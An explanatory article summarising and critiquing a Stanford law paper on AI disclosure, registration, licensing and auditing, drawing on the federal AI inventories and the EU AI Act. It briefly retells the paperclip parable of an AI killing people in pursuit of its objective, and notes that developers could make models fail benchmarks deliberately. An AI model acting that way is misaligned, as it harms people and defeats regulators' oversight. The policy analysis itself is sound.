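# "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem": the Stanford paper on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

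## What is the paper, and what does it mean by regulation's "alignment problem"?

Governments have fairly few legal tools for controlling the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They can require companies to publish facts about their systems (disclosure), file those facts with an agency (registration), get permission before releasing a system (licensing), or have it checked (auditing). *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, is a law review article about whether these tools would work in the United States. Its eleven authors ask whether anyone knows how to do what such rules would require, whether the federal government could enforce them, and whether compliance would reduce the harm that prompted them. Their answers are mostly discouraging, but they do not oppose regulation and end with their own proposals.

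### Authors, versions and occasion

The lead authors, Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence, were Stanford students when the work first appeared, Guha in law and computer science and Lawrence in law and public policy. The corresponding author, Daniel Ho, is a Stanford law professor who directs the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. The other authors include the computer scientists Percy Liang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the law professor Colleen Honigsberg, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This mix of fields suits their argument, which is partly that computer scientists propose fixes that may be illegal while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

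They wrote the piece for a 2023 George Washington Law Review symposium. On 15 November 2023, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published a seven-page summary for policymakers, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, with a link to the full draft. The law review published the finished article in December 2024 with its core argument almost unchanged. The draft has a footnote about what is likely to happen "by 2024", and the published version changes the year to 2025. The published article cites some later law, including the final text of the European Union's AI Act, but it describes what AI could do in 2023, when GPT-4 was the state of the art.

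A run of proposals in the US Senate prompted the paper. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked whether Altman's tools should need one too. Altman agreed and said OpenAI had been calling for it. He also told Senator John Kennedy that a new agency should license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, doubted the need for a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, built on regulators' existing powers. On that question, Guha and colleagues are closer to Montgomery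 than to Altman.

Two proposals followed within four months. Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on 27 July. The bill was mainly about large online platforms. According to the press release from Warren's office, *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), a new commission would police companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, and a dominant platform that repeatedly broke the law could lose its licence to operate. The bill extended to AI because some of those companies also develop it.

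In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, released a one-page framework for regulating AI directly. In the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and data, and report adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database. The framework therefore contains all four of the tools that Guha and colleagues examine. Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year.

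Industry's enthusiasm did not last, and about two years after the first hearing, Altman and other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, Tech Policy Press reported. "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" was written earlier, when a hurried licensing law seemed possible and its authors wanted Congress to slow down.

### The four regimes

The paper sorts the proposals by whether the information reaches the public, whether the government reviews or approves anything, and whether the duty applies before a system goes on the market. The definitions use "developer" for whoever builds an AI system and "deployer" for whoever puts it to use, such as a bank that buys software to score loan applicants.

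| Regime | What the rule requires | Information public? | Government review or approval? | Applies before release? | An example the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or deployers tell the public about a system's performance, training data, design or uses | Yes | No | No | A Connecticut bill of 2023, S.B. 1103 |
| Registration | Developers or deployers give information to government regulators, sometimes with penalties for using an unregistered model | No | Limited | Yes | The EU AI Act |
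| Licensing | Developers or others must meet set criteria before they may build or deploy certain systems | Maybe | Yes | Yes | The Warren–Graham bill |
| Auditing | An auditor verifies that a system complies with regulations, best practices or standards | No | Yes | No | New York City's hiring audit law |

Guha and colleagues call these classifications approximate, and the categories do overlap. Registration becomes disclosure if an agency publishes what companies file, and an audit works as a licence if a company may not deploy a model until officials have reviewed the audit. The brief also defines an audit as a check made before or after deployment, while the article's table places it after release. A bill that mentions only registration may contain most of what licensing involves, so the labels are useful mainly as a reminder to look at what a bill would make people do.

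### Two kinds of feasibility

In the article, technical feasibility means that agreed engineering methods exist for doing what a rule requires. Sometimes no method exists. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have required AI providers to watermark deepfakes or otherwise label them by technical means. A watermark is a hidden signal in a system's output that a detector can later recognise, and Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that watermarking might not yet be feasible for text. In other cases, several methods exist but conflict. "Fairness" has many mathematical definitions, and researchers have proved that a single system generally cannot satisfy certain of them at once, so a statute that only requires AI to be fair leaves each company to choose its own definition. A method may also work but undermine something else of value. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions faces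 all three problems: methods for explaining the most advanced systems are weak, experts dispute which to use, and some make the predictions less accurate.

Institutional feasibility is the executive branch's capacity to develop a rule and carry it out, which depends largely on staff and authority. Fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service, and the authors add that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI systems at the time. A technically feasible rule can therefore still fail because, for example, engineers know how to test a model for a fault but the agency in charge employs nobody who can interpret the results.

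The authors deliberately set aside a third kind, political feasibility, which covers whether Congress could pass the law at all and whether regulators could survive the politics of applying it. They call this an important caveat, because real rules are often imperfect on purpose, as the best their sponsors could get through. This is a large omission, since a legislator rarely has the choice between a flawed licensing scheme and a well-designed one, and the usual alternative is no scheme. Politics was the first obstacle for the Warren–Graham bill. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists a single action, the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

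### The analogy with AI alignment

In AI research, the alignment problem is the concern that a system may not advance human goals and values. The authors explain it with a well-known parable. A shortage of paperclips is hurting productivity, so a chief executive orders an AI system that will make as many as possible. The immensely powerful system kills people, including the chief executive, to get more material for paperclips.

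The parable has three levels. The value is productivity, the objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the behaviour is killing. Researchers call the gap between value and objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between objective and behaviour the inner alignment problem. The paperclip machine followed its instructions, but the chief executive had given it an objective that was a poor substitute for what the company needed, and the machine was powerful enough for the difference to be fatal.

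Regulation has the same levels. Lawmakers begin with a value, such as privacy, and write an objective into a rule. The behaviour is how companies respond. When these levels don't match, the authors call it vertical misalignment, or regulatory mismatch, an older term from regulatory theory. They trace the idea to a 1982 book by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, on regulators who fail to match the tool to the problem. The comparison with AI is loose, because companies can lobby over the wording of their instructions, which the paperclip machine could not, and lawmakers can amend a bad rule after they see what it does. It is useful because it makes the reader check separately whether the rule fits the value and whether the behaviour fits the rule.

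A privacy law that merely said "use differential privacy" would sound strict but might require nothing. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that software provides by adding random noise to data or to statistics drawn from it. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Adding or removing that record can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. Whoever runs the software chooses ε and δ. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an observer learns almost nothing about any individual. With ε at 10, it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee at all. A company could comply with the law at either setting. Guha and colleagues call such a requirement mathematical window dressing unless regulators also give guidance on the settings.

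The 80% rule in hiring is the paper's main example of an objective that can undermine the value it is meant to serve. The rule comes from guidance by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority's, that is prima facie evidence of disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. Many companies have turned this guidance into a target for their hiring algorithms.

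Suppose an algorithm selects 50 of 100 majority applicants and 35 of 100 minority applicants. The ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The company finds that one input, a test of job skills, accounts for much of the gap, and deletes it. The algorithm now selects 46 majority applicants and 39 minority applicants, which raises the ratio to about 0.85. But if the test was the best predictor of job performance, the algorithm now makes more mistakes about applicants in both groups. It wrongly rejects some minority applicants whose test scores would have got them hired. The value here was fairness, but the objective was a ratio of 0.8, and the resulting behaviour was to discard good evidence.

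According to the authors, companies commonly meet the rule by discarding inputs that correlate strongly with group membership. The harm depends on how often those inputs are valuable, which the authors do not show. If an input only records the preferences of biased former managers, the company may do well to drop it. The brief also raises the legal concern that an algorithm held strictly to 80% may start to look like a quota, which antidiscrimination law disfavours. A company that follows the agency's number could therefore move closer to a different violation.

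A mismatch can also occur when a rule targets the wrong thing. A tax on AI computing meant to reduce data centres' carbon emissions would cover only one of many uses of electricity, and the authors think a general carbon tax would fit better. Computing power is also an awkward target because people who fear that AI could destroy humanity may want the government to restrict access to computing power, while people who fear that a few firms will own the industry may want the government to subsidise it.

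### When the values themselves conflict

That last disagreement would remain even if the rules were drafted perfectly. "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" calls this kind of problem horizontal misalignment, or value conflict, in which two things people want from regulation work against each other even when each rule does its job. The main example is the tradeoff between protecting privacy and detecting bias.

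An agency cannot tell whether it denies a benefit to Black applicants more often than white ones unless it knows which applicants are Black. A 2021 executive order on racial equity directed federal agencies to assess such disparities, but the Privacy Act of 1974 requires them to collect as little personal information as they can, a principle called data minimisation. Citing research by Arushi Gupta, Ho and others, Guha and colleagues report that 21 of 25 agencies pointed to data problems that hindered these assessments. Differential privacy can worsen the conflict, since the noise that hides individuals may also blur differences between racial groups.

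"Data challenges" is a broad phrase, so the Privacy Act did not necessarily stop all 21 agencies that report them. Congress could ease the conflict by letting agencies collect data on race for assessments alone and barring them from using it in individual decisions. That would still trade some privacy for some knowledge of bias, and somebody would have to set the terms. The authors object to listing privacy, fairness, accuracy and transparency together in a bill as if a developer could simply deliver all of them.

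### The bioweapons example

The article opens with an episode from 2010, when a scientist announced a life form made with the help of a computer and Congress held a hearing amid fears that amateurs could create plagues. No such disaster followed. The authors see the 2023 alarm about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as closely similar, and they use the comparison to ask whether restricting AI would reduce the danger.

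Much of that alarm came from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens and gave pointers on how to obtain them. The MIT researchers concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible as soon as anyone credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. News of the exercise contributed to proposals to license the models, register them, restrict openly available ones and even stop their development.

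Guha and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what a determined person could already find. In an appendix, they compare the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia and judge the two substantially similar. They add that chatbots often make things up, so a convincing answer may be wrong.

The appendix is weaker evidence than it looks. Wikipedia closely matches the chatbots' answers on which pathogens could cause a pandemic, but its passages on the later steps are mostly general remarks about biosecurity, while the chatbots were more specific. The authors also knew what to look for because they had the chatbots' answers in front of them, which a novice with an encyclopedia would not. The MIT exercise has the opposite weakness. As the article describes it, no second group of students tried the same task with only a search engine, so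 the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. A controlled trial in which novices attempted the same work with and without a model would come much closer to measuring the marginal risk. Both pieces of evidence also concern the chatbots of 2023. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia can't be assumed to hold for those of 2026.

The authors' second argument, which does not depend on that comparison, is that a would-be attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well as information. Making biological weapons is also already illegal. In a footnote, the authors ask which is likely to grow fastest: the number of open models, of laboratories able to make pathogens, or of companies supplying the raw materials. If it is models, laboratories and suppliers may be better points of control. The authors suggest investigating laboratories outside the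 industry's voluntary screening group and auditing contractors that handle pathogens. A ban on large open models would leave attackers free to use smaller or proprietary ones, and might deprive the public of the testing that has drawn attention to weak laboratory safety.

This part of the case has held up better, and more capable models arguably strengthen it. If chatbots lead more people to seek access to laboratories, it matters more that someone checks who gets in. This doesn't rule out rules for models. A government can inspect laboratories and also restrict the riskiest models, and if a model could coach a beginner through the practical work, laboratory controls would catch fewer of the people they are meant to stop. The authors accept that biosecurity risks could conceivably justify some limits on future versions of the most advanced models. They say the decision should depend on how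 much the limits would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge and what drawbacks they would have.

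## Would disclosure or registration tell the public and regulators what they need to know?

The companies that build AI models hold most of the information a government needs to judge whether limits on those models would do more good than harm. Disclosure would give that information to the public, and registration would give it to an agency. Both look easier to run than licensing because neither requires officials to approve anything. Guha and colleagues think the difference is smaller than it looks, because officials still have to know what to ask for and be able to check the answers.

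### What a disclosure rule can demand

American lawmakers have long favoured disclosure, and federal and state laws contain hundreds of disclosure requirements, in fields from securities to food. The AI proposals work at three levels. An institution-level rule makes an organisation list what it uses AI for, as Amsterdam and Helsinki do in public registers. A system-level rule covers details of one system, such as its training data or its scores on standard tests. A prediction-level rule covers a single output. For example, a bank might have to tell a rejected applicant that software scored her application, which facts counted against her and how certain the result was. Part of that duty predates modern AI, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already makes lenders give reasons when they refuse a loan.

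Disclosure is also easier to agree on than a ban. Lawmakers must agree that face recognition does more harm than good before they can forbid the police to use it, but they need only agree that the public ought to know about its use to make police departments disclose it.

But some of the information lawmakers want does not exist. Guidelines from the Federal Chief Information Officers Council call for developers to "outline potential impacts or risks" of a project. A developer may be able to do that for a system with one narrow job, but can only guess for a model that thousands of other firms will adapt. Securities law also treats companies' forecasts as guesses, and protects companies from liability when those forecasts prove wrong. Without similar protection, an AI disclosure rule would probably lead developers to list every conceivable risk, which would protect them but give readers little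 useful information.

Requiring explanations is harder still, because a developer can always produce something that looks like an explanation, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether it is right. Large platforms make millions of predictions a day, so having to explain each one could be ruinously expensive. It is less certain that the requirement would make predictions less accurate, since some researchers dispute that accuracy and clarity conflict.

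Guha and colleagues take three tests from the legal literature on disclosure and apply them to the information that developers can supply. The reader must be able to understand the information, act on it, and verify it, directly or through someone else.

Disclosures can fail to inform people because there are too many of them, as well as because they use jargon. Californians ignore the state's cancer warnings and Europeans ignore cookie notices because both are everywhere. One remedy is to have an expert interpret the disclosure, such as a doctor who reads the technical details about a diagnostic system and tells the patient what matters.

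People can act on information only when they have a choice to make. Fuel economy figures help a buyer compare two minivans, but not choose between a minivan and a two-seat convertible. "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" identifies two such choices with AI. A buyer chooses a product, and a user decides whether to follow its output, as a doctor does before ordering another test. For both choices, the useful facts are how often the system errs and for whom.

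"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" favours having developers disclose test results rather than training data, partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from a description of its training data. Meta trained Galactica on carefully selected scientific publications, and it still produced plausible scientific nonsense, much like models trained on the open web.

The argument is persuasive for buyers, but it undervalues disclosure of training data. If a model has already seen the test questions during training, its score overstates its ability, and an outsider who knows nothing about the data cannot tell. The authors raise this problem when they discuss registration. Disclosing training data may therefore tell consumers little but still be necessary for checking the test results they receive.

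Supporters of disclosure often propose "nutrition labels" for AI, but food labels themselves get little independent checking. The Food and Drug Administration gave up random sampling of food products decades ago, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Company accounts are more trustworthy, partly because shareholders with a lot of money at stake can sue over false statements, and because analysts turn the filings into something ordinary investors can use, such as a share price. AI has no comparable group of litigants and analysts.

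Even an accurate and readable disclosure can backfire. In several studies of advisers with conflicts of interest, those who disclosed the conflict gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable turning it down.

### The federal government's list of its own AI

The paper's main evidence comes from a disclosure duty that the government imposed on itself. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. An earlier attempt to compile such a list had taken a team of about thirty Stanford students more than a year, because the uses were scattered among hundreds of agencies and officials who did not agree on what AI was.

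The agencies did no better. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched the public record for up to 220 agencies in late 2022. Roughly half had published no inventory, even among those that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers could see only public documents, so they may have missed some compliance with other parts of the order, but the inventories had to be public. Customs and Border Protection initially refused to classify its face scanning of travellers as AI. The system appeared in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory only after academics pointed out the omission.

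The inventories have since grown. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025, five times the number that 21 agencies reported for 2023. It reports a 69% rise since 2024, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise. The percentages differ because GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while the Brookings percentage implies a starting total of about 2,100.

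The two percentages also don't measure how much more AI the government uses. NASA's total went from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the whole increase on the Brookings count. A spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that NASA had changed its reporting to include research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI. The count also misses some of the most widespread uses. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office that runs the inventory, agencies don't have to describe every use of off-the-shelf commercial products, only certify that such uses exist. Yet OMB reports that more than three quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community are also left out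 of the count.

The entries that matter most are often incomplete. Agencies must give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies can also avoid the category by deciding that a system merely assists a human. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays any part. In April 2026, agencies had to bring their high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. Around that time, several revised their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label. Some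 of these changes may have been fair corrections, but removing the label also lets an agency comply without changing the system. This is the mismatch between objective and behaviour that Guha and colleagues warn of.

According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January 2026 inventory now includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to compare people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not finished assessing its impact and had set up no way for people to contest a result. The disclosure fails the second test for someone agents have just scanned, who can do nothing with the information. It is more useful to legislators and campaigners, who can ask why the agency deployed the app before planning the safeguards.

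The Small Business Administration shows why the third test matters. It published its first inventory in March 2026, and its officials could not explain to auditors why there had been none before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they blamed staff turnover and missing records. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that six months later, the agency's inspector general found that the new inventory left out a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Although the project could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, managers said it was not high-impact, and the inspector general disagreed with them.

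In each of these cases, an outsider with time or legal powers caught the failure. GAO had also caught failures in an earlier audit of 23 agencies, and told 15 of them to add required information. The inventory is now far better than it was in 2022, in large part because people kept checking it. A disclosure law for private companies would need similar outside checkers, and they would face lawyers arguing that the information is a trade secret.

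### What AI companies publish by choice

For companies, the nearest thing to an inventory is an academic scorecard that Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem", helps run. It rates the developers of foundation models, large models that other firms can adapt to many uses, on 100 indicators of openness. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Companies revealed least about their training data and the computing power they used.

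The averages are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies it had not scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI, which explains some of the drop. The scores still give little reason to hope that companies will become more open voluntarily. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on any industry-wide incentive. That strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure, which California had already adopted for some facts in its frontier AI law. The lack of openness also means that people usually can't check developers' test scores against their training data.

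### Which systems would have to register?

Registration might get companies to share information they refuse to publish, because an agency can keep it confidential. But the rules must first define who has to file. The proposals that Guha and colleagues examine use four kinds of criteria for this, and each can include companies that should be exempt or miss ones that should file.

| Trigger | Example | How a risky system could escape | How a harmless one could be caught |
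|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models able to do severe harm to public safety | Users add abilities after release | Officials lack an agreed measure and play safe |
| Compute | Models trained with more than a set amount of computation | Better methods give smaller models the same abilities | A model can be large without being dangerous |
| Benchmark score | A score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions test | The developer adjusts the model to fail | The model saw the answers in training |
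| Field of use | The EU AI Act's list of sensitive areas, such as law enforcement | The danger arises in a field outside the list | The definition of AI takes in ordinary software |

Regulators care about what a model can do, which is the hardest thing to determine and keeps changing after release. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), find better ways to prompt it, or connect it to other software. An agency could correctly find that a model is below a capability threshold, and that finding could be wrong a few months later even if the developer does nothing.

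Developers can measure the compute used in a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, and can estimate the total before the run begins, but compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do. "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" predicted that officials would repeatedly lower any compute threshold as small models improved.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, and may change the threshold without new legislation. Because officials can correct for the threshold's errors in either direction, the Act meets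 much of the objection that compute does not track risk, provided the Commission has people who can recognize those errors.

A count of training operations is less useful for detecting changes made after training. A small amount of fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour considerably while adding almost nothing to the count. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and the count doesn't include that computation.

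Any fixed threshold also encourages companies to aim just below it. When the United States barred exports of powerful chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed and sold slower ones that fell under the limit, and a year later the government tightened the rules. "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" calls this cat and mouse, but also makes the fairer point that regulators must decide when such behaviour is evasion and when it is success. If the slower chips did hold back the uses that worried the US government, the rule worked as intended. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid registering may have built a less dangerous one, or one with the same abilities despite its size. Regulators can't tell which from size alone.

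A trigger set too low would instead bring in so many filings that the agency would be less likely to notice the few that mattered. In 2023, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models. If one in a hundred had to register, the agency would receive over 1,200 filings from that site alone. Many would come from academics and volunteers, whose experiments supply much of what the public knows about these systems. A rule that discouraged them would leave the government knowing less. These problems arise mainly with triggers based on field of use or modest ability. A threshold like the EU's exempts almost all academics and volunteers, because they cannot afford training runs of that size.

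Even a perfect trigger would not ensure compliance. Sponsors of many clinical trials must report their results to a federal database, and there is little doubt about which trials the rule covers. Yet a study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation. Fines for late reporting can reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health have been reluctant to impose them. This failure to act against known violators is arguably a more worrying precedent for AI than Nvidia's workaround.

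### The case for a registry

The paper's best argument for registration is a modest one, that it would give each model an official name and a known developer. If two hospitals reported dangerous advice from a chatbot, nobody could tell without this information whether the reports concerned the same model, whether it was still in use, or whom to call. A system for reporting accidents after release can hardly work without it. Registration may also improve conduct directly, as it did among hedge funds, which misreported less once they had to register. It could also make test results more credible. Medical researchers register a trial before they run it so that they cannot quietly change what they were measuring, and AI developers could do the same with their safety tests.

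Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the paper's eleven authors, had already gone further in July 2023, when he, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large models, starting just above the size of GPT-4. "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" cites this proposal among those whose size thresholds might soon be out of date.

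Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, answers that objection by arguing that the threshold is meant to identify models the government doesn't yet understand, rather than the point where models become dangerous. Only developers understand the newest models, so the threshold should move as new ones appear. Developers would report how much computation and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they had run, and what they knew of the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test, and the filings would stay confidential. Officials would learn enough to decide whether further rules were necessary.

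Enforcement would rest largely on customers. Businesses buying access to a model would have to check that it was registered or pay a penalty, just as employers must check that a new worker has the right to work. Foreign developers would need to register if they wanted American customers. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not looked for, the government could suspend the registrations of the models concerned and quickly halt their use. Hadfield would also register AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as making purchases and signing contracts with little supervision. Registration would tell a supplier cheated by an agent whom to sue, much as company registers now name someone who can receive legal papers.

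This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds miss risk, since a registry meant for learning can tolerate some errors about whom it covers. It is weaker on verification. Customers can confirm that a model is registered but not that the developer's filing is true, so Hadfield relies on expert staff and on penalties for fraud. Officials might be as reluctant to impose those penalties as they have been with clinical trials. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers to check that it is registered. The power to suspend a product also makes the registry more like a licensing authority, so companies would be more guarded when describing the product's risks.

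The United States briefly had part of such a system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size and to share the results of certain safety tests, though it did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hadfield writes that the country now has no AI-specific registration scheme, whereas China registers algorithms and chatbots. The inventory of federal uses also began as an executive order, but it survived the change of president. It had the advantage that Trump's first administration had created it and Congress had since made it law.

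## Could governments license or audit AI systems effectively?

A developer can carry on with its work once it has filed a registration form, but licensing makes that work illegal until officials approve it. Officials must therefore decide in advance what is safe enough, and they share the blame when they are wrong. An audit law can leave the checking to private firms, but somebody still has to write the standard and make sure the auditors are honest.

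### What a licence would cover

Licensing proposals differ over which activities need permission. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would let a company build a powerful model without a licence, but not deploy it. A development licence would be required before training begins. A licence can also apply to whoever does the work, as a doctor's does. The Warren–Graham bill comes closest to this, since a dominant platform would need a licence to operate, and its senior executives would have to certify every year that it was obeying the rules. Some organisations also want licences or professional standards for individual data scientists.

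The main case for licensing models comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI. They argue that the most capable models can develop dangerous abilities nobody predicted, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have access to a model, and that a model's abilities spread when others steal or copy it. A fine cannot undo any of this, so regulators have to check models beforehand. Guha and colleagues describe the proposal as covering only models that pose very severe risks to public safety. A developer would get a licence for wide deployment by showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company does. A development licence would cover models that might leak or that a company never meant to release widely. It would require protection against theft, a risk assessment before each training run, and practices such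 as keeping a register of incidents.

Guha and colleagues do not really dispute this argument about timing, but they doubt that officials could make the decision well. Their doubts apply less to a development licence, because inspectors can check whether a company guards its models properly without knowing how customers will use them.

### Approving something that keeps changing

Officials would have to choose which models need a licence, using the same imperfect triggers as for registration. Mistakes would be more serious, because a company that registers needlessly wastes some time on paperwork, while one that needs a licence cannot sell its product until it gets one.

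Regulators would also need a standard for granting the licence. They can crash-test a car because they know roughly how cars crash, but a foundation model has no particular task to test. This is a serious problem for a licence that certifies a model as safe or fair in general. It matters less if officials look for a few specific dangers, such as practical help with making a pathogen, which they can test for regardless of how the model is normally used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took this approach voluntarily in 2023. It promised not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse, and suggested that outsiders might have to verify its testing at higher levels of risk. Guha and colleagues think such a policy could easily become a licensing regime with audits.

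Even a sound approval may become outdated. Developers often update models to fix faults or adapt to new conditions, and an update can change how a model behaves or make it easier to attack. Requiring a new licence for every update would delay repairs, but requiring none would let a company sell a substantially different model from the one approved.

The FDA has faced this problem for years, because medical devices that use AI need its permission. It approved the first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. To handle updates, it has begun to accept "predetermined change control plans", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the original approval covers them. Under the FDA's 2023 description, a plan could cover limited updates over time but not a move to a new setting or group of patients. This restriction matters because a system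 trained in one hospital may do worse in another.

The FDA's record with medical devices shows that a government can license AI products in large numbers, but it is a weaker precedent for general-purpose models. Each medical device does a narrow job, so the FDA knows what to measure. Most also reached the market by a shorter route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A model with new abilities has no such predecessor. Change plans also fit general-purpose models less well, because they suit a manufacturer that can predict what its next version will do. The FDA's procedure for new drugs would be slow. The median review of a standard application took 10.1 months in 2018, and AI developers often replace a model sooner than that. Reviews once took far longer, and researchers suspect that the FDA sped them up partly by relying on less evidence.

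Guha and colleagues suggest trying regulatory sandboxes before any licensing regime. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and both sides learn about the risks. Under the EU's current timetable, set out in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), every member state should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

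Companies sometimes support regulation because few of their competitors could comply with it. Guha and colleagues consider licensing the clearest example of this danger in AI. Large developers can afford lawyers and long tests that a start-up may not be able to, and established firms will lobby over the licensing criteria. Strict licensing could leave a few companies in control of the most advanced models and keep those models from the outside researchers who find their faults.

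As part of its evidence, "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" cites a study of 63 of the 355 medicines that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, which put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. This estimate covers all spending on research and development, including money spent on drugs that failed. A company would have to pay for much of that work even without a regulator, since it would still need to find a drug that worked. The figure shows that the industry is expensive to enter, but not how much of the expense comes from licensing.

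Frontier AI is already expensive to develop, so a licence for only the largest models would probably exclude few additional competitors. Like the EU's compute threshold, it would not apply to small developers. Licensing hiring or medical software would threaten competition more, because small firms can build it.

"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" acknowledges that research on occupational licensing is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupation and lowers the pay of comparable workers without a licence. In some professions, stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller gains in quality. But studies of previously unregulated health occupations, such as midwifery, found that licensing improved the service. AI development is closer to those occupations before licensing than to a licensed profession making its requirements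 stricter.

All of this research is about licensing people, so it is most useful for judging proposals to license data scientists. This includes the history of licensing laws that, combined with racist admissions policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in medicine and plumbing. The research is much less informative about licensing a model that one company builds and millions of people use. The evidence on lobbying is more relevant to AI models. States are more likely to license health occupations where physicians' groups lobby, and AI companies have just as much reason to influence the rules that govern them.

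The competition argument also depends on who needs the licence. The Warren–Graham bill would burden only dominant platforms, so it could hardly protect them from start-ups. Guha and colleagues criticise the bill because a rule for dominant firms would have missed OpenAI, which was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both criticisms, because exempting small firms gives up some safety and including them gives up some competition.

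### Who checks, and against what?

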